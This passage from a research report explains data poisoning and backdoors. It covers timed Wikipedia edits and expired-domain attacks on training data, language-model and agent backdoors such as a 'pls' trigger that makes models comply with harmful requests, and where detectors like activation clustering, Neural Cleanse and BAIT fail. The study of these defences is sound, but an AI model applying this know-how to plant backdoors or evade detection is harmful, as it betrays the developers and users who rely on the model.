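The studies also appear to disagree about whether clean training removes a backdoor. The German questions with English answers directly opposed the planted behaviour. The agents' clean training taught them to use commands and reply safely, but probably included little or nothing about the company's file paths, so it did not train them to drop the false rule. The amounts of poison also differed greatly. Neither difference fully explains the Llama result, in which clean examples unrelated to the harmful requests removed the backdoor. However, that poison entered during fine-tuning, through relatively few examples,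 whereas Hu and colleagues planted theirs throughout pretraining.

Hu and colleagues tried to plant the agent backdoor with 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the success rate was zero every time. With 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. With 50,000, it did so on 0.8%, which suggests that chance plays a large part in rates this low. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%. The share of poisoned data may matter for this behaviour after all, but each of these figures comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely. Nobody has yet shown that a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a complex behaviour.

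### How outsiders reach the training data

Both studies begin with the poison already in the training text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put it there. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker who buys such a domain can serve a different image to everyone who later downloads the collection. The buyer controls the images but not the captions, the reverse of the riverside attacker's position.

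For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections that each list hundreds of millions of images. To see whether people still downloaded such collections, the team bought several domains listed in each of ten of them and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

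An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate to within about half an hour when it will reach a given page and make a false edit just beforehand. The edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this method could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and a larger share in most of the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

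Souly and colleagues calculate that 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection of pretraining text. That is more than the 0.1% in the agent study, but poisoning that much text would require a huge number of edits. Inserting 250 documents is far easier. But Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

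Text on the open web also has to survive the filters that developers use to remove spam and low-quality pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines text that outsiders post through public discussion features on other people's websites. It presents a method to estimate how much of this text remains after crawling and filtering, and concludes that such posts are a possible route for an attack.

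Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison the two image collections they checked. Six of the collections have since added hashes, short codes computed from each file that change if the file changes, so a downloader can discard any image whose hash does not match. This stops the attack but also discards images with harmless changes. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot until editors have had time to correct it.

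An attacker can also target the files that developers download to build an agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Someone who alters a checkpoint directly does not need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor, although advanced AI agents can detect such edits. A developer who adapted an altered checkpoint could inspect every training example and still miss the backdoor.

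### A fixed number in a survey of 2,000 clusters

The fine-tuning results do not apply directly to the riverside attack, because a river is a different kind of trigger from an invented phrase. It is a coincidence that the survey's 2,000 clusters fall between the 1,000 and 100,000 examples that Souly and colleagues used, and that the attacker's 80 false labels fall between 50 and 90.

In the experiments, the trigger phrase appeared only in poisoned examples, whereas every correctly labeled riverside village contradicts the false rule. The attacker therefore has to falsify a share q of the riverside labels, not a fixed number. If the government surveyed ten times as many villages and 5% of them were still beside rivers, the attacker would need 572 false labels instead of 58. A language model's training text would contain a similar conflict if normal sentences often followed the trigger phrase,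 but the experiments did not include that case.

The pretraining figure is even harder to apply to the satellite model. In this survey, 250 false labels would be 12.5% of the data and more than twice the number of riverside clusters. A document also contains far more information than a label, which is a single wealth score. The 250 poisoned documents held about 420,000 tokens, and each document gave the model hundreds of random tokens to predict after the phrase.

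Another advantage of the fine-tuned models was that they had already learned to process language from enormous amounts of text, so they only had to learn a new response to a few words. A poverty model might have to learn to recognise rivers from the same 2,000 images that teach it the false rule, unless its developers start from a network that already detects water.

Later clean data would probably be more effective against the riverside attack than clean training was against the agent backdoor, because new surveys would include rivers. If the government retrained the model on the old survey and a second survey of the same size with correct labels, the riverside prediction would rise from 17 to 31, and the payments to riverside households would stop.

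## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

A developer who suspects tampering but has no second survey can search the training file. Most search methods train a network on the suspect data and then examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each example. The two best-known methods date from 2018. Newer methods outperform them, but researchers still use both for comparison.

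### Splitting each class into two groups

A poisoned network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because it detects the features of such a sign. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a sticker because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the activations should therefore differ. Their method has five steps:

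1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Sort these records by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups of similar records with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. One clue is the relative size of the groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group usually held about 15% of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. The new network gave genuine examples their recorded label, but it assigned most poisoned ones to their true class.

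With 10% of the handwritten digits in each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. Chen and colleagues suggest that, because the network had not been trained to tell these digits apart, their activations differed less from one another than from those of the poisoned examples.

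### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every example a score instead. For each class, they find the direction in which the activations vary most. If rᵢ is the list of activations for example i, r̄ is the class average and v is that direction (the top singular vector of the centred activations), the score is

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

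The developer removes the highest-scoring examples from each class and retrains the network. The developer has to guess the largest number of examples that the attacker could have poisoned, and the number removed is 1.5 times that guess.

Suppose a class has ten images and the network computes two activations for each. Four genuine images have activations (0, 1), four have (0, −1), and two poisoned images have (10, 0). The class average is (2, 0). The first activation varies most, so v is (1, 0). Each genuine image scores (0 − 2)² = 4 and each poisoned one scores (10 − 2)² = 64. The developer removes the three highest-scoring images, which include both poisoned images and one of the genuine ones.

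The method works when the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² the largest variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that a cut-off on the distance along v separates the groups almost completely if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The rarer the poison, the further apart the averages must be for this guarantee to apply. They must be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 11σ apart if 5% is. The method can also work when the averages are closer than this.

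In the original experiments, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 photographs, using a single coloured pixel or a small shape as the trigger. One round of removal usually left fewer than ten poisoned images, and the retrained networks misclassified images with the trigger about as rarely as an unpoisoned network did. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

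The removal also discards a lot of good data. To remove 500 poisoned images, the developer deletes 750 from each of the ten classes, and about 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted images are genuine. This barely reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks, but a poverty survey has far fewer examples to spare.

### How the two methods fared later

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays, using a white square as the trigger. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

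| Training images poisoned | Poisoned share of the target class | Poison found by clustering | Ranking score, spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

Both methods failed when half of the target class was poisoned, although the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version ignores any group larger than 35% of its class. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the small example above suggests a reason. With eight poisoned images and eight genuine ones, the class average would be (5, 0). The score measures distance from that average, and both groups would be equally far from it, so every image would score 25 and the poisoned ones wouldn't stand out.

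Clustering also raised false alarms, flagging at least 3% of the images in two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data. Other tests had already shown that the early results did not carry over to every dataset. Activation clustering mostly failed on satellite images, as described earlier. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that every defence it tested failed in at least one test when several attackers poisoned the same data. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs.

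### Why every search needs an assumption

Both methods treat poisoned examples as outliers, an approach that Khaddaj and colleagues trace to robust statistics. A statistician who knows that genuine measurements follow a bell curve can recognise some false ones because they don't fit the curve. Nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, so the pasted hats and tennis balls described earlier are hard cases, as are deer antlers, a natural trigger for the "deer" label in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every example with an unusual feature that strongly influences the model's answer would flag many clean ones.

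Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions that existing defences make about the data or the attack. They propose a fifth, which is in the last row of the table. The final column shows how each assumption applies to the riverside attack.

| Assumption | When it fails | Riverside attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different activations | The attacker designs the poison to avoid a difference | False labels do not change the images, so falsely and honestly labelled riverside villages look alike |
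| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The trigger is larger or more natural, like a hat | A river can cross the image anywhere |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model predict clean ones | The attacker edits images but keeps their correct labels | True, but the honest riverside labels do not help predict the false ones either |
| Useful features appear in more examples than the attacker can alter | The model needs rare features to be accurate | The attacker alters 80 of only 100 riverside labels |
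| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | A natural feature is stronger | Another landscape feature may have more influence |

*RPP* (2026) presents a detector with mathematically guaranteed performance, including on datasets whose classes differ greatly in size. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, any such guarantee must still depend on an assumption about what separates poison from ordinary features.

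### Removing the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues justify the last assumption by arguing that if some other feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger first. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when k other examples with it are in the training data. For a classifier, the output measures how strongly the model favours an example's recorded label over the alternatives. The feature's strength is

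s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A backdoor succeeds only if g rises from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so s(k) must be large somewhere in between. The assumption compares the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of examples.

The developer doesn't know the trigger, so the method has to search for it. The researchers trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. From the results they estimated how much including each training example raises or lowers the output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another and scored each example based on how often it appeared in such groups. Finally, they removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

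They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and the table shows four of them. The figures are accuracy on images carrying the trigger, so a high number means the defence worked. In the "correct labels" attacks, the attacker edited images of the target class without changing their labels. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier method based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help predict clean ones.

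| Attack and share of data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

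Activation clustering barely helped against the false labels. Removing the strongest feature was the only defence that worked against all eight attacks, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

One attack initially violated the assumption. It used so many poisoned examples that half of them were enough to teach the model the backdoor fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data solved the problem, but a developer would not know in advance which subset size to use.

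The same problem could arise with the river. In the earlier linear model with a penalty of λ = 20, training on k riverside villages gives a riverside prediction of 45 − 28k/(k + 20). A sixth village lowers the prediction by 0.86 points, but a fifty-first lowers it by only 0.11. A search that trained on random halves of the survey would therefore assign little influence to each riverside village.

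A natural feature might also have more influence than the planted one. If the survey included 100 coastal villages that were really 40 points richer than the rest of their images implied, the coast would have more influence than the false river rule, which shifts labels by 28 points. The method would then remove accurate coastal records first. Training 100,000 models would take little compute, though, if they were linear models fitted to 2,000 clusters.

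### Two countries with the same file

Two countries could have identical training files even if an attacker falsified the scores of 80 riverside villages in one, while floods made the corresponding villages poor in the other and every score there is correct. A detector that uses only the file must behave the same way in both countries, so if it has a 90% chance of flagging the attack, it also has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm in the flooded country.

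Activation clustering might well find the riverside villages. The method works on classes, so the developer would first have to group the wealth scores into bands. Suppose 200 villages are correctly labelled below 20, and the false labels add 80 more. Then 29% of the villages in that band would be poisoned, which is close to the share that clustering handled well in the X-ray test. The falsely labelled villages probably have better roads and more buildings than the truly poor ones, so k-means could separate them. But it could instead split the band into desert and farmland, or find no clear division.

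Suppose it does separate the 80 villages, and the developer applies Chen and colleagues' retraining test. The model trained without them learns about rivers from the 20 remaining riverside villages, whose scores average 45. It predicts about 45 for the 80 suspect villages, far above their recorded scores of 10, so the test flags them as poisoned. This is correct in the first country, but in the flooded country the developer would delete the records of 80 poor villages, and their residents could lose their payments.

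Some evidence suggests that natural triggers are hard to detect by clustering in practice. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied backdoors that arise in networks without poisoning. It applied activation clustering to sets of images with and without examples that triggered these backdoors. A score for how cleanly each set split in two did not distinguish sets with triggers from sets without them, and many sets without a trigger looked more suspicious than sets with one.

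*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses a different clue, how well the model fits each label. Networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than their real task, so poisoned examples tend to have small errors. The method selects the half of the data with the smallest errors and trains the network to do worse on the rest. This produces a strongly backdoored network, which the developer uses to identify the poisoned examples before training a clean model.

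This method would work only weakly at first against the riverside attack. The false labels are 7 points from the model's prediction of 17. If errors elsewhere follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 44% of the other villages have errors smaller than 7. Selecting every village with an error of up to 7 points would include all 80 false labels and roughly 840 genuine ones. The poisoned share would rise from 4% to about 9%, and later rounds would have to raise it further.

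### Screening against label-only attacks

Label-only attacks on photographs have defeated most screening methods. Xu and colleagues tested their attack, which searches for an easily learned natural feature, against nine recent defences, some of which remove suspect data while others repair the model. Six left the attack's success rate at 100%, and two reduced it to 88% and 72%. The most effective defence, MSPC, looks for examples whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied, and it reduced the success rate to 24%. The attack succeeded 87% of the time on average across the nine defences, compared with 11% for the original BadNets attack.

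Methods designed for accidental labelling mistakes did no better. Five training techniques meant to tolerate wrong labels failed, probably because they are designed for random mistakes and these follow a rule. CleanLab, a tool that looks for labels to which a model assigns low probability, also failed to isolate the false labels, because the model gave them probabilities as high as those of many correct labels, or higher. The same problem arises in the riverside example, where the false labels fit the model better than the honest riverside labels do. But Xu and colleagues caution that other label-cleaning methods or settings might work.

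Some label-only attacks also spread their false labels across several classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined FLIP, the method from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that chooses false labels using a stand-in model. In an attack meant to make trucks look like deer, FLIP changed 1,500 labels. Of these, 203 were on images that didn't show a truck, and 291 of the new labels weren't "deer". A defence that assumes all the poison is in one class would miss part of it. The riverside attacker could similarly vary the false scores, which would also avoid leaving 80 suspiciously identical values of 10.

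Screening can still help people decide which examples to check. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends the spectral and clustering methods for quick triage of mislabelled data. Other scores then rank the suspect examples for human inspection. An inspector checking the satellite model's data would need more than the image, because nobody can read a village's wealth score from a picture with 30-metre pixels.

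### What a few trusted labels add

The best recent results come from methods that start with some examples known to be correct. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 such trusted examples per class. For each suspect example, the method finds the weighted average of the trusted activations in its class that is closest to the example's own activations, then subtracts that average. A large remainder is only weak evidence of poisoning, because a clean example may be unusual. The method therefore looks for a pattern shared by the remainders of many examples in one class, and flags the examples that show this pattern much more strongly than the trusted ones do.

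Yang and colleagues tested their method against twelve attacks on three image collections. On average, it found at least 99.7% of the poisoned examples in each collection and wrongly flagged no more than 2% of the clean ones. Retraining without the flagged examples reduced the attacks' average success rate to below 1%. The method removed nothing from unpoisoned data. Each of the eight older methods tested for comparison failed against at least one attack in every collection. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, found only 86% of the poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, even though the researchers had given it the target class and the number of poisoned examples.

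None of the twelve attacks changed only the labels, so these results may not apply to the river case. Thirty trusted examples per class is also a lot for a survey. With ten wealth bands, the developer would need 300 trusted villages, equivalent to 15% of the 2,000 clusters.

A much smaller number of reliable scores could distinguish the attacked country from the flooded one. Suppose the developer obtains them for 30 villages chosen at random from those that really are in the poorest band. In the flooded country, 80 of the 280 poorest villages are beside a river, so the sample should include eight or nine of them. The chance that it includes none is about (200/280)³⁰, or 1 in 24,000. In the attacked country, almost none of the truly poor villages are beside a river, so the sample should include none or perhaps one.

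Comparing the file with trusted scores for riverside villages would show even faster whether the data was poisoned. In the attacked country, 80% of the riverside scores in the file are false, so a random sample of three would include at least one false score more than 99% of the time. Independent scores are hard to get, though, and may require surveying the villages again.

Knowing which examples are poisoned can be even more useful than knowing which are clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used only 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22, and the method removes those more like the poisoned images than the clean ones. Against attacks aimed at a single test image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples and removed no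 more than 2% of the data, though between a third and a half of the removed images were clean.

It was less successful against four backdoors, reducing their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%. Another method, FLARE, worked better against all four, but it discarded so much data that the resulting models were right only about half the time. The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. The method removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took equal numbers of examples from each class, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random.

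All of these attacks changed images and left labels correct, the reverse of the riverside attack. If an auditor confirmed that two riverside labels were false, a similar method might find the other riverside villages. But because it compares only images, it would also flag the 20 with correct labels. The developer would have to check the flagged villages' labels separately or discard all the riverside data.

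Checking the scores against a known relation between rivers and wealth is cheaper than collecting new ones. If an earlier survey found that riverside villages averaged 44 points, a fall to 17 would need an explanation. A flood severe enough to cause it should appear in other records, such as relief spending or satellite images from that season. This evidence is weaker than trusted labels because real events can change the relation, and it would be useless if the same people had falsified the earlier survey.

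## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A ministry that bought a finished poverty model without its training data could not look up which villages the seller had recorded as poor. It could still run the model on images of its choice and examine the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

The US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) studied this problem in TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 and used the word "trojan" for a backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data.

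Papers on this problem often don't make clear whether a method detects that a model has a backdoor, finds the trigger, or works out what the backdoor does. Someone who wants to know which villages gain from a poisoned poverty model needs to know the trigger, while a buyer can decide whether to accept or reject the model without it.

### The smallest change that works on every image

The best-known search method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), exploits the shortcut that a small trigger creates. To make an ordinary network classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign, someone would have to repaint much of each picture. If the network has a backdoor, a few pixels are enough. The buyer needs some clean images and follows four steps:

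1. Choose a label t and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Find the smallest patch that makes the network give the label t to all the images.
3. Repeat this for every label.
4. Flag any label whose patch is abnormally small.

In the second step, a mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ holds the colours to paste in. Applying them to an image x gives

changed image = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

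The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

[average loss on the changed images, with t as the right answer] + λ × Σ m

The first term is low when the network outputs t, and the second is low when the patch is small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The last step compares each patch with the median, because one tiny patch would distort an average:

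anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a network has seven labels with patches of 10, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it have a median of 10. The smallest patch has an index of 90/14.8, or about 6.1, so the buyer flags its label. The next smallest has an index of 1.3, which is below the cutoff.

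Wang and colleagues tested the method on networks that classified digits, road signs and faces. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. The buyer can learn what the backdoor does from the flagged label. The patch reveals less about the trigger, because the search accepts any pattern that produces that label, whether or not it resembles the attacker's mark.

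### Why a river escapes this search

The riverside model predicts a number, so it has no labels to compare. A buyer could divide the wealth scores into ten bands and treat each one as a label, but the bands have an order. Moving a village from 45 points to 38 takes a smaller change than moving it to 5, so patch sizes would differ even without tampering. The buyer could instead look for the smallest patch that lowers every prediction by 28 points, the drop that the false river rule causes. But that search produces only one patch, and the buyer would have no others to compare it with to judge whether its size is abnormal.

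The river's form is also a problem, because Neural Cleanse pastes the same pattern in the same place on every image, whereas rivers bend and differ in width and colour. The search could still partly succeed, since a model that recognises rivers anywhere might respond to a pasted strip of water. But the strip would cover hundreds of pixels, and replacing that many pixels of road with sand might lower the prediction as much. Even if the strip stood out, the search could find the same strip in a model trained on clean data from a country with poor, flooded riverbanks.

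Reese and colleagues list similar limits for methods that reconstruct a trigger, known collectively as trigger inversion. These methods assume that the trigger is consistent and small, and they work less well when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

One experiment in the TrojAI report is more encouraging about natural triggers. In a public competition in 2024, entrants tried to produce pictures from which people could recognise the triggers for 16 backdoors planted in an image classifier. A TrojAI test team reconstructed a rough patch for each target class, had a model describe it in words, and used an image generator to make it look more natural. The organisers then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

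| Trigger | People who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 92% |
| Strawberry patch | 17% |
| Elephant-skin texture over the whole image | 5% |
| Sandwich in the photograph | 88% |
| Fork in the photograph | 85% |
| Apple in the photograph | 3% |

The search therefore found some ordinary objects very well. But the team knew that the backdoors existed and which classes they targeted, and a buyer would first have to find out both.

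### TrojAI's blind tests

TrojAI hired research teams to build detectors and a separate group, led by NIST, to test the detectors. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from reading road signs to spotting malware. In each round, they released some models for the teams to learn from and kept others hidden. The teams submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran on its own computers without a network connection, so the teams couldn't inspect the hidden models by hand.

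Many of the planted triggers did not fit the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse. Some worked only on one class of image, in one position or in one colour, and others were filters that tinted the whole picture. If a trigger works on only one class, the buyer has to search every pair of original and target classes, which takes 380 searches instead of 20 for a model with 20 classes. Purdue University's team cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by working on one label at a time and favouring labels whose patches were small or shrinking fast. For models that locate several objects in a picture, older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, but the teams had 10 minutes.

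The table gives results for the trigger inversion teams from Purdue, Indiana University and the research institute SRI. The ranking score is the same measure as before, applied to whole models instead of training examples, so a score of 0.5 is still no better than guessing.

| Test round | Best ranking score | Lowest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
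| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | one team only |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | one team only |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | one team only |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures probably overstate how well the approach works, because they come only from the 17 of the programme's 24 detection rounds in which Reese and colleagues say it worked acceptably.

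Other teams used weight analysis, which examines a model's weights without running the model. They computed statistics from the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. This is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. A ministry would also need a collection of similar poverty models, including some it had backdoored itself, and the classifier would learn to recognise backdoors of that kind.

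Such detectors may work poorly on backdoors that their builders have not seen. NIST ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue group's detectors transferred better with each round. But these early rounds all used artificial road signs pasted onto street scenes, so they differed from one another much less than road signs differ from satellite images.

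A buyer using a detector with a high ranking score also has to choose a cut-off, the probability of a backdoor above which to reject a model. The programme first judged detectors on the probabilities they gave and heavily penalised confident mistakes, and teams learned to adjust their probabilities to avoid the penalties. One team won a round on this measure with a detector that gave only 0 or 0.92, although another of the team's entries ranked the models better. IARPA then made the ranking score the main measure, which removed that incentive but did not set a cut-off.

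The cut-off matters because backdoors are presumably much rarer outside the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models it checks have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in 1,000 does, fewer than 1% are.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Some came from models that were bad at their task, and others from shortcuts that clean models had learned from their data. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans, and one of their cases resembles the river example. Schools often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, so a model trained on aerial images may use the pitch to recognise schools. An army could then hide a base from the model by building a pitch on it, without altering the training data.

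One test team looked for such weaknesses in a model trained on a collection of more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of place. The model classified 67% of images correctly. For each kind of place, the team asked whether errors depended on something that should not matter, such as cloud cover, the hour, the month or the location. If the model gets a share p of n images wrong under one condition and a share p′ of n′ images under another, the test statistic is

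z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unusual if the condition makes no difference.

For military facilities, z was −14.3 when the team compared images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with all others. It was −15.5 for longitudes from 30° to 60° east, where the model made fewer errors. The team tried many time windows and regions and kept the most extreme value for each, which exaggerates the scores, though chance would hardly produce values this large. The cause is less certain because the calculation treats hour and location as independent. If most of the morning images came from a few countries, the apparent effect of the hour might only reflect location.

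In another test, on road-sign networks, a buyer could have told such weaknesses from planted backdoors by how often they fooled the model. The testers searched each network for small patches that would fool it. After they set aside patches that had merely rediscovered a planted trigger, none of the small patches placed on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always.

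That would be much harder with natural triggers. In the 2024 competition, planted patches worked on 92% to 98% of images, but planted natural objects, such as the fork and the apple, worked on only 18% to 43%. The networks and images were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a planted natural trigger may be no stronger than a shortcut the model learned by itself.

### A perfect score on language models

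The detectors' best results came in April 2024, on seven-billion-parameter models that the testers had fine-tuned to produce a fixed sentence after a fixed trigger phrase. Purdue's method, BAIT, searches for the sentence rather than the trigger. A model trained to recite a sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words at unusually high probability. If it does, BAIT reports a backdoor and the sentence it produces, but does not find the trigger.

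BAIT ranked all 12 hidden models correctly, and did so again in a revised version of the round, on its first attempt and without any adjustment. The result is impressive but rests on few models. If six of the 12 were clean, a detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39% on clean models in general, at the 95% confidence level. In wider tests on 125 models, including three that the team had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, BAIT's average ranking score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods.

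These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the testers noticed that the model finished the phrase whenever it was given "mercury". They later planted a subtler behaviour: the model answered the question properly, then shifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The advertisements varied with the question, so a method like BAIT had no fixed sentence to recover.

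Every trigger in the April 2024 round also had to work more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took four detectors with perfect scores and ran them on 12 models whose triggers all worked less often than that. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so a weaker backdoor is not always much harder to detect. But the strongest backdoor in the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built worked only about half the time on a single try, so the April round would have excluded it.

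Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. A perfect score in TrojAI need not contradict this, because the programme's language models had at most nine billion parameters and it did not test reasoning models or agents.

### Looking for the trigger itself

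In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to recover triggers from language models they had poisoned. They used six public models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of attacks, a trigger such as "pls" made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

They assumed that the defender has the model's weights but no training data, and already knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue that the search is hopeless without that knowledge. A detector looking for any rule that changes the model's behaviour after a phrase would find an almost endless number of harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". In their experiments, the defender therefore searches only for the trigger.

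The simplest method was to attach words to harmful requests one at a time and see which words made the model comply. The search covered 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens, and in one model the trigger ranked only in the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak, so many inputs could now get past their safety training.

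They then used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, to build a suffix that made the model comply. The search found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they also rewarded suffixes for disturbing the model's internal signal for refusal, the jailbreaks became more effective, but the recovery rate was still 0%. Like Neural Cleanse, this search accepts any input that produces the behaviour. Image searches can favour the smallest patch, but favouring the shortest suffix may not help here because a jailbreak may be as short as the real trigger.

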